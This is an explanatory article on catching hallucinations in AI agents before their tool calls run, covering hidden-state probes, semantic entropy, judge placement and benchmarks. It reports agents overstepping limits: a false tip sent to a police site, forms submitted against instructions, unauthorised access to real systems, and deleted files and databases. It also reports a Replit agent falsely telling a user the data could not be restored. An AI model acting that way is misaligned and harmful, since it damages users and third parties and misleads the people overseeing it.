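# Detecting Hallucinations During Generation, Before an AI Agent Acts on Them

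## How a model writes, calls tools and can be read from inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Sometimes it adds content that nothing supports, such as a court case that never took place or a travel date that nobody mentioned. Researchers call such content a hallucination or a fabrication. A hallucination misleads whoever reads it in a chat window. It can also cause an AI agent, a system in which software carries out what the model writes, to book the wrong flight or overwrite a database record.

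Hallucination detection is the automatic search for this content. Many detectors work on the finished text. Others use the numbers that a model computes as it writes, so they can give a warning before the text is complete and before any software acts on it. These internal detectors depend on how a model produces text and how an agent turns that text into actions.

### Tokens and hidden states

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and begins again with the longer text. It may pick the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the token stays in the text, and whatever follows has to fit it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is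 the". Pluto was once the smallest planet, so "smallest" is a likely next word, but few true endings remain after it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the largest. Similarly, "Tiztoutine has a population of" must be followed by a number, whether or not the training data contained one. A model filling in an empty date field on a booking form is in much the same position.

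Before each choice the text passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in both models that Azaria and Mitchell studied. At every layer the model holds a vector for each token. This is the hidden state, and in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters it is roughly 4,000 numbers long. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

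Here x(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, which adds information from earlier tokens, and m(ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network, which adds information learned in training. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the state at the last layer.

A hidden state therefore holds more information than the token it produces. The characters "2027" look the same whether a model copied them from the user's message or made them up. The computation behind them may differ, because attention had a date to retrieve only in the first case. Experiments can test whether this difference is detectable in the hidden state, and the results vary by layer. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to process low-level features of the text and the last layer to deal mostly with the next word. On prepared sentences, their classifier did best at layer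 20 of one model and layer 16 of the other.

### The agent loop

A language model cannot carry out an action, such as making a booking, by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "emits a structured request", other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. This request, known as a tool call, contains a function name and a set of arguments in a format that software can parse. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division, with the application running the code. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search.

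An example from *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) illustrates the loop. A user types "I want to fly to Sydney". The agent has a tool, `book_flight`, which takes the arguments `from`, `to` and `date`. Suppose the agent then continues as follows.

1. **Reason.** The model works out that it lacks a departure city and asks for one. The user answers "Melbourne".
2. **Write the call.** The model writes `{"name": "book_flight", "args": {"from": "Melbourne", "to": "Sydney", "date": "2027-03-19"}}`. The user has said nothing about a date.
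3. **Dispatch.** The software recognises a complete call and sends it to the airline.
4. **Read the return.** A confirmation comes back, and the software adds it to the model's context as text.
5. **Continue.** The model reports success, or goes on to book a hotel for the same night.

Between the second step and the third, there is a short interval when the call has been written but has not yet taken effect. After that, the made-up date is harder to remove. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop, in which the agent updates its memory from both its last action and what it observes, then uses that memory to plan its next action. The made-up date is now part of that memory, and the airline's confirmation makes it look correct.

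A model can also fail by not calling a tool when it should. For example, it might make up a plausible confirmation number instead of calling `book_flight`. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) call this "tool bypass" in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*.

### Hallucinated relative to what?

The word "hallucination" covers several kinds of failure, and a detector built for one may miss another. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge would mark it as correct. The paper proposes always stating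 which reference the output is checked against.

An agent can hallucinate relative to three references: the world, a set of supplied documents, and the user's request. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature is wrong about the world, because Jon Fosse won. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and a summary says it beat them, the summary is a hallucination. By the usual convention for summaries, so is a true detail that the article does not contain. When the reference is the user's request, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh count an argument as hallucinated if the user never provided it, explicitly or implicitly, even when the guess is sensible or turns out right. Such an argument is an ungrounded parameter, and the call above contains one even if the traveller did want 19 March. But a date worked out from "tomorrow" is grounded, because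 the user provided it implicitly.

These definitions differ slightly. Under the formal rule of Liu and colleagues, an output hallucinates only if at least one of its claims is false by the chosen reference; a claim of unknown status does not count. The conversation about Sydney neither confirms nor contradicts 19 March, so the rule, read strictly, does not count the invented date as a hallucination. The wider definition is more useful for software that spends other people's money. It also means that a checker needs to see the conversation, which shows that nobody chose 19 March 2027, because a web search cannot establish that this is the wrong day to fly.

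### The linear probe

The simplest internal detector is a linear probe, a classifier with a single layer of weights. In the notation of Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, who use probes to flag invented names and dates token by token, it comes down to one line:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The vector h is the hidden state of a token at a chosen layer, and the vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The result p is the estimated probability of a hallucination. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes h, and a few thousand multiplications per token are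 few compared with the billions the model performs.

Most of the effort goes into training the probe. Researchers run the model on many prompts, save the hidden states, and label each one 1 for hallucinated or 0 for sound. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels. The model's own weights do not change. The labels may come from human fact-checkers, a second model with web search, or a test environment whose designers know what the user has and has not said. Each model needs its own probe. A hidden state has 3,584 numbers in the Qwen7B model that Healy and colleagues tested and 4,096 in their Llama-3.1-8B, so the probe weights for one do not fit the other.

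A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. This may be a general sign of fabrication or something incidental, such as a topic on which the model does badly. Researchers can distinguish the two only by testing the probe on a different kind of data, called out-of-distribution data.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

A probe returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. For example, a probe might score ten tool calls, giving the four hallucinated ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six sound ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Recall is the share of hallucinated calls that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound calls that it flags.

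| Threshold | Hallucinated calls flagged | Recall | Sound calls flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated call scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Here the hallucinated call scores higher in 21 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but an operator has to choose one row of the table, and AUROC does not show which rows are available.

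The labels should be checked as carefully as the detector, because labelling mistakes affect both a probe's training and its score. Obeso and colleagues tested their automatic labelling by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling caught 729 of them (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names and other entities they had left unchanged.

### Three levels of access

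Probes require white-box access, meaning access to the model's hidden states. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has it. Customers of commercial services usually see less. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, while others return only the text.

Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's uncertainty with little computation. Token entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and perplexity is high when the token it wrote was unlikely. Neither measure separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. Azaria and Mitchell found that one model gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The true sentence is longer, and each extra word lowers a sentence's probability because the probabilities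 of its tokens are multiplied together.

Semantic entropy is an attempt to measure doubt about meaning only. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model several times, ten in their main experiments, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They then group the answers by meaning: two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. Finally they measure the spread over the groups,

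H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where, in the simplest version, p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Ten answers that all mean Paris give H = 0. Six for Naples, three for Rome and one for Berlin give about 0.90 with natural logarithms. This version needs no probabilities from the model, only its text, and Farquhar and colleagues used it on GPT-4, which at the time exposed neither probabilities nor hidden states. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier on hidden states.

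Generating five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much computing time as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds more. An agent that needed the result before dispatching a tool call would have to wait for both steps to finish.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method catches arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one attempt to the next, but misses errors that the model repeats. A model can easily repeat an invented argument. If it fills in the same Friday every time, H is zero. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested semantic entropy on ungrounded parameters from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored an AUROC of 0.64 on tasks like those used to tune it and 0.46 on a different set, which is no better than guessing.

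### Early work on internal detection, 2023 to 2024

In a paper first posted in April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed them to a model and recorded its hidden states. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five topics to tell true sentences from false ones, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after they tuned the threshold on part of that set. "Knows", in the paper's title, is a strong word for this level of accuracy. In March 2024, Su, Wang and colleagues used the idea to build a detector that runs during generation. Their paper, *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, argues that checking finished text is slow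 and ignores how the error arose. Their method, MIND, needs no human labels for training. It cuts a Wikipedia article off just before a name, lets the model continue, and labels the continuation correct if it starts with the right name and hallucinated if the name doesn't appear at all. This rule is rough, because a model can continue truthfully with a different name. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) still includes MIND but trains it on labelled examples, because the original labels depend on the Wikipedia setting.

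Kossen, Han and colleagues combined the two lines of research in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (June 2024). They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state of a single answer whether the entropy was high or low. The method required sampling only during training and did not require known correct answers. The probe worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On question sets not used in its training, it scored 2 to 10 AUROC points (on a scale of 100) higher than probes trained on correctness, though it did not match full sampling. The ranking of the two kinds of probe depends on the test. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested both within the same datasets in 2025, on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Azaria and Mitchell's approach scored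 between 0.69 and 0.82 and Kossen and colleagues' between 0.64 and 0.78. All of these experiments tested factual statements and answers to questions, and none involved tools.

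## How a fabrication becomes an action, and when a judge model is too late

The invented travel date reached the airline because the model wrote it into a tool call. Fabrications also reach the outside world less directly. In some cases, every argument of the call is correct, and the false content is in the text around the call or in something a tool returned.

### From invented text to executed call

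An invented argument can also be free text. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. In the form's text box, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned. Search Engine Journal points out in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the page described no suspect. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases but did not rule out submitting forms.

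Anthropic reads the transcript as the model composing example content, without trying to deceive anyone. If so, this is an unusual hallucination, because the same sentence would have been harmless in a draft but became a witness statement once the form was submitted. A detector trained to recognise factual mistakes might not flag this kind of text.

A model can also get the function name wrong. If it calls a tool that does not exist, software that checks names against a list rejects the call and returns an error, so the mistake usually just wastes a step. Calling an existing tool that does the wrong thing, such as `cancel_booking` when `get_booking` would have answered the question, is more dangerous. The name is on the list and the arguments parse, so the software runs the call.

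In tool bypass, the model makes no tool call when it fabricates a result. The harm comes later, when the model emails its made-up confirmation number to the traveller or passes it to another tool. A check that runs only on tool calls therefore misses the moment the number is made up. Soni's *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark for such failures, distinguishes skipping a needed tool from calling it and ignoring the result, and from calling it and adding unsupported information to the result.

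Misreading a tool's result can do more damage than either. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to move some files into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the agent reportedly misinterpreted a failed attempt to create the folder and that Gupta's files were permanently lost. According to Gupta and the model's own explanation, which Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* relays from Mashable, the command to create the folder had probably failed without an error message, and only the last file survived. This is plausible because a move command can treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file, so each file overwrites the one before it. The arguments of the move commands matched Gupta's request, but the folder they referred to did not exist.

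Anthropic's October report contains a milder case. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

### Returns that are false

Sometimes the agent correctly reads a tool's output, but the output is wrong. The tool may be a search engine that found an inaccurate page, or another language model whose hallucination the agent receives as evidence.

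Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents pass such content on. They gave 14 models three kinds of tool and changed each tool's correct output only in the part that mattered for the answer. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share among items the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

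| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer, such as the former German chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises a document | One main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | A number up to twice or down to half its true size, with the sign reversed in half of the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

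An agent searches the web because it may not know the answer, so a high adoption rate alone is not a fault. The override rate is harder to excuse. All 14 models could say without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading the altered search results. Agents also adopted 12.6% of the false answers that were unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Four stronger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the plausible false search results and had override rates between 33% and 40%.

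In many of these runs the model had noticed that something was wrong. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code executor, they had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and written down the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content from search or code warned the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when a tool returned them and 1.8% when the user supplied the same calculations, although the models also had no tool in the user condition. Telling the models to verify conflicting returns with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy on correct returns.

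It is unclear whether better models will solve this. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that could consult a graph neural network, which classifies items by their links to one another. Stronger models adopted the network's output more completely, even where they had better alternatives of their own. The harm from bad tools can also exceed the benefit of good ones. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents given persistently misleading feedback could do worse than the same agents with no feedback.

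### Acting without the evidence

An agent may also act on a premise it never checked. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent picks the right charge and amount and issues the refund, but never looks up whether the charge was a duplicate. A checker that searches for ungrounded arguments would let this call pass.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark built around this failure. It has 656 invented cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare operations. Each interactive case has a prewritten list of the facts an agent must establish before each consequential action, meaning a call that changes something outside the conversation. The agent does not see the list. A program records which facts the agent has established and which entity each fact describes, so reading $49.99 from charge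 C1 does not count as knowing the amount of charge C2. The program then scores the run without a judge model. People who reviewed 300 of its decisions on whether the evidence supported an action disagreed with five.

The benchmark covered five models, each running in two agent programs. In tasks that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of the runs in which an agent acted had it acting before it completed the required investigation. When agents completed the investigation first, 93% to 100% of runs succeeded for nine of the ten model-program combinations.

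In a further experiment on 43 of these tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and changed nothing else. The agents should not have acted at all without it, but the three combinations tested still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases (46.5% to 53.5%). Removing the record lowered the rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points. Failure to look for the record explains little of the remaining action, because 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action included a call to the tool that should have held it, though the call may have come after the action in some runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The agents acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, when the person making the request said that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory.

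SafeActBench scores what an agent looks up and does but not its reasoning, so the results cannot show whether a model made up the missing fact or never considered it. In both cases, the software executes a call that nothing in the conversation supports.

### What a false value does to later steps

Once the airline's confirmation repeats the invented date of 19 March, an agent that then books a hotel for the same night can copy the date from a genuine document. A checker that tests only whether the date appears in the context will approve the booking. To catch the mistake, it would have to trace the date back through the confirmation to the first call and detect that the user never gave it.

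Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, tested how long a bad return remains visible in a model's probabilities. They replayed 53 customer-service tasks from an online shop and altered one order record in the middle of each. In one version an error message replaced the record. In a second the order had a different but legal status, and in a third the payment method was a valid-looking one that did not belong to the customer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored how surprising each return x was, per token:

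S = −(1/|x|) log P(x | c)

They computed S twice, first with c containing only the description of the tool's format and then with the conversation added. They call the second value minus the first G, and it measures how the conversation changes S. G was negative for all 53 true records because the conversation made them easier to predict. A record that contradicts the conversation should have a higher G.

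The error message's format alone made it surprising in all 53 tasks. The false payment method raised G in 30 of 37 tasks, and in all 30 the correct identifier had appeared earlier in the conversation. G did not rise in any of the six tasks where the agent had not yet looked up the customer's details. The false order status raised G in 26 of 46 tasks, about as often as expected by chance, since recognising the contradiction often required reasoning from the shop's rules.

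One call later, the two kinds of failure had quite different effects. The researchers left every later return unaltered, so any change in its score had to come from the earlier bad record. After an error message, G was higher in all 51 tasks that had a next step. After a false status it was higher in 22 of 45, and after a false payment method in 18 of 37, with median changes close to zero. G therefore no longer changed consistently in response to a false value in a valid format, even though the value was still in the context. In the 16 tasks where the model had been at all undecided about its next action, the false payment method never changed which action was most likely. These results come from one small model scoring prepared conversations, and other signals may last longer. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on three models' hidden states just after the code executor's first return,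 and the probes separated false results from true ones with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. However, many of the false results had the wrong sign, which makes them easier to detect than a plausible but false order status.

Errors also combine. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then calculate with it. Mean accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones. All of this favours checking a value when it first appears.

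### The timeline of a tool call

The usual argument for instant detection is that later checks come too late. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* states that by the time a human reviews the trace, "a malformed transaction has already cleared". This is true of a person who reads the trace afterwards, but whether a judge model is also too late depends on when the software runs it.

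| Moment | In the flight example | What an alarm can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Argument written | The model writes "2027-03-19" | The rest of the call, and the booking |
| Call completed | The closing bracket appears | The booking |
| Dispatch | The software sends the call to the airline | Nothing, unless the airline allows cancellation |
| Return | The confirmation enters the context | Further steps that rely on the date |
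| Next step | The agent books a hotel for the same night | Any steps after the hotel |
| Review of the trace | Someone, or a judge model, reads the record | The same mistake in later runs |

For the Philadelphia tip, the last interval was very long. The Pulse of NH reports that the tip was submitted at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and that the police were notified on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". A judge model that read the transcript the same night would have cut the delay to minutes, but the tip would still have been in the police department's records.

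### Three places for a judge

A judge that runs after the whole task has the most information, because it can compare the final answer with every tool return. This lets it catch tool bypass, such as when the agent reports a booking number without having made a booking call. It runs only once per task and doesn't delay the agent's work. It can stop a false answer before the user reads it and prompt someone to reverse any actions that can be undone, but it is too late for a payment that has gone through or a message that someone has read.

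A judge placed after each call reads the return before the model continues. It can't stop the call that produced the return, but it can stop the next one. This is also the earliest point at which a judge can catch a false or misread return, because there is nothing to read until the call runs. In Gupta's case, checking the disk after the command to create the folder, before the agent moved any files, would have shown that the folder was missing.

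The third position is before dispatch. The software holds the completed call, gives it to the judge with the conversation, and runs it only if the judge approves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic uses in this position for a different kind of misbehaviour, attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also runs monitors over finished transcripts.

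A judge before dispatch can therefore stop an irreversible action, as long as it detects the error. This requires a second inference, and the agent must wait for it. If a judge takes two seconds and an agent makes 30 calls, the checks add a minute. An operator can reduce this delay by judging only the calls that change something. In SafeActBench's single-action tasks, a correct run needs about 6.5 lookups on average and then one action, so a judge that skipped the lookups would run once instead of seven or eight times. But skipping them is risky, because the agent may base its action on a false result from a lookup.

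A judge also depends on the evidence the agent has collected. Lin, Cao and colleagues gave three model-and-software combinations 100 single-action tasks, each with complete evidence and a valid proposed action. The models recognised the action as permissible 95% to 99% of the time, but succeeded in only 28% to 52% of the same tasks when they had to collect the evidence and act for themselves. Ruling on a proposed action is evidently much easier than preparing one, which is encouraging for judges. But a judge in a working system sees only the evidence the agent gathered, and has to notice what is missing. A harder version of the test had equal numbers of actions to allow, block and defer, and supplied the proposed action whether or not the models had to collect the evidence themselves. Among the six combinations with complete data, the advantage of ready-made evidence fell to between 5 and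 22 percentage points for five and reversed for the sixth. Direct tests are still needed to compare the accuracy of judges with that of internal detectors.

A detector that reads hidden states has its score ready at about the moment the call is complete. It needs no second inference, so it is faster and uses less computation than a judge that checks the call before dispatch. An alarm in the middle of the call adds little safety, because software cannot parse half of a JSON object and so normally runs a call only once it is complete. The airline receives nothing whether the alarm comes at the last digit of the date or at the closing bracket. The earlier alarm does save time and computation, especially when the call is long. At 50 tokens per second, the end of the flight call takes a fraction of a second to generate. If the agent is writing a file of 2,000 tokens and invents a software library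 in the first line, stopping there saves about 40 seconds.

However, if the software starts the first of several calls while the model is still writing the others, each call needs its own check when it is complete. In a chat, the reader may see each word as the model writes it. A detector that waits for the end of the answer is then too late, just as a judge is too late after a call has been dispatched.

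### Sandboxes, undo and human approval

For much of what agents do today, a well-built system should not need instant detection, because no single call should be able to do permanent harm. If a coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and a person decides later which changes to keep, a judge that runs after the task is early enough.

But isolation can fail, sometimes without anyone noticing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Search Engine Journal describes another of Anthropic's cases, in which an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.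 Some actions, such as booking a flight, are also useful only when the agent takes them in the real system.

Undo works best when it does not depend on the agent. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's database and then wrongly told the user that it could not be restored. The user tried anyway and recovered the data. In the other case he discusses, Gemini CLI could not repair what it had done. Undo also requires someone to notice the error while it can still be reversed, so late detection is acceptable only up to a deadline. If a traveller has a day to cancel a ticket without charge, a judge that runs overnight could meet that deadline, but a review after 72 days would not.

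Human approval is also a check before dispatch, but a person replaces the judge model and the wait is usually longer. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users require permission before certain actions, and that some programmers prefer to let it run on its own, partly to save time. Approval is most reliable when the person approving is also the source of the missing value. The traveller who sees "19 March" on the screen knows they never chose it. A clerk who approves refunds sees a real charge and a correct amount, but cannot tell whether the agent checked for a duplicate unless the screen also shows the evidence.

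The remaining cases are irreversible actions that an agent takes on live systems without supervision. One was the Philadelphia tip, which the model sent late on a Saturday night during a test that ran on real websites. A spam flag on the police department's side kept it from the investigators.

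## Flagging invented names, dates and citations token by token

A check before dispatch helps only if it can tell invented values from correct ones. Ordinary prose is a good place to test this because a web search can often show whether a name or date is right. Obeso and colleagues built their probe for long prose answers, such as those about a court case or a medical treatment. The probe scores every token as the model writes, and a high score means that a name, date or citation is probably made up.

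### Entities instead of claims

Many fact-checkers for long answers work on whole claims. A claim such as "She joined the court in 1981 after a decade in private practice" is complete only at the full stop. A checker then usually rewrites it as a statement that makes sense alone, and the rewritten version no longer matches particular tokens in the answer. Scores for whole sentences or paragraphs have a related weakness, because they do not show which detail is false when a text mixes true and false details. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) aims to address this with a dataset annotated at a finer level.

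Obeso and colleagues label entities, meaning short stretches of text that someone can look up, such as the name of a person or organisation, a date, a quantity or a reference. An entity begins and ends at known tokens, so each token can carry a label and the probe can react as soon as the entity appears. In answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the median labelled span was five tokens long.

The detector still flags each token one step late, because the model computes a token's hidden state only after choosing that token, while processing it to pick the next one. Software that shows an answer word by word would have to delay the text slightly to keep a flagged date off the screen. The delay hardly matters for a tool call, because the software waits for the complete call before running it anyway.

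### Labels from a model with web search

Training a detector to flag invented details requires many examples of them. Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, an existing set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and wrote a set ten times as large, LongFact++. It contains questions on 1,000 narrow topics, requests for biographies, requests for text with references, and questions about landmark court cases. They left out less famous cases because the models often refused to answer questions about them, which left nothing to label.

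Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Under its instructions, an entity was correct only if it existed and fit the sentence, so a real judge named in the wrong case counted as an error. Labeling cost about $0.70 per answer, or about $5,600 for the 8,000 long training answers from each of the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

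The labeller's recall on planted errors was 80.6% because it failed to pick out 175 of them. When it did pick out a span that coincided with a planted error, it always marked the span correctly. On 50 labels from real answers, human checkers agreed with the labeller 84% of the time. Using the larger Claude Opus 4 instead of Sonnet to label 224 test answers raised the probes' AUROC by about 0.01, so the results do not depend much on which of the two does the labelling. However, two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

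The false positive rate of 15.8% may matter more than the misses. A true but obscure detail is hard to confirm by search, so it may be labeled as invented. A probe trained on such labels could learn to flag obscure details as well as invented ones, and test labels from the same source would count those flags as correct.

### Teaching the probe where the error sits

The probe reads the hidden state at about 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in the smaller Llama and layer 76 of 80 in the larger. It could learn from token labels alone, with the usual cross-entropy loss. For a token with label y (1 for hallucinated, 0 for sound) and score p, this loss is

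CE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The training loss is small when the probe's score agrees with the label and grows quickly when the two disagree. But a label covers a whole span, and the error may be in only part of it. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002". If the year is wrong, every token in the span is labeled 1, even though "born in" would fit equally well before the correct year. Training on token labels alone therefore pushes the probe to raise its score on those two words as well.

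They therefore combine the token-wise loss with a second term for each labelled span s:

L(span) = CE(y(s), max p(i) over the tokens i in s)

The span term uses only the highest score in the span. Suppose the probe gives "born", "in" and "2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, treating the year as one token. If the year is invented, the token-wise losses are 2.30, 2.30 and 0.11, so most of the penalty comes from the two harmless words, while the span term is only 0.11. If the year is correct, the span term is 2.30, because the high score is a false alarm. To keep this loss low, the probe must give at least one high score in an invented entity and low scores throughout a correct one.

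The token-wise part of the loss gives much more weight to tokens inside labelled spans than to the rest. This is sensible because the labeller misses some invented names. Those names look like ordinary text in the training data, so equal weights would penalise the probe fully for flagging them.

### Adapters that change the model

A linear probe reads the hidden states without changing them. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model and trained together with the probe. The adapters change the hidden states so that invented entities are easier to separate from correct ones. This also changes what the model writes, because the same states determine the next token.

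To limit this side effect, the training loss can include a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each token, the penalty compares the adapted model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, and it is zero when they are identical. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the penalty's strength. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's. MMLU is a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

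| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The penalty stops the detector from noticeably damaging the model it monitors, and lowers the detection score by only 0.004. The paper's main result for this model, 0.894, matches the scores of the versions with no penalty or a very weak one, so an operator who uses the penalty should expect a slightly lower score.

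With weak restraint and a probe at the last layer, the adapted models sometimes became more careful. When asked for a referee's name, Llama-3.3-70B still gave a wrong one but added that it could not confirm it. Obeso and colleagues present these cases as anecdotes.

### Results on long answers

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probes clearly beat semantic entropy. Each cell shows AUROC, followed by recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

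| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (medical answers, none in training) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions, none in training) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The HealthBench row is the most encouraging because the probes' scores did not drop on medical questions they had not trained on. LongFact++ includes medical prompts, though, so the subject was familiar. Three other models, of 7 to 24 billion parameters, gave similar results on LongFact with only 2,000 labelled answers each. The probes' scores also varied little between names, dates and other types of entity.

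Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage on long answers. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and compared their meanings. A sentence in the middle of a biography can have many true continuations, so the samples may differ even when the model is not hallucinating. On short answers, where the question determines what should come next, simpler measures also did well. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, plain token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92.

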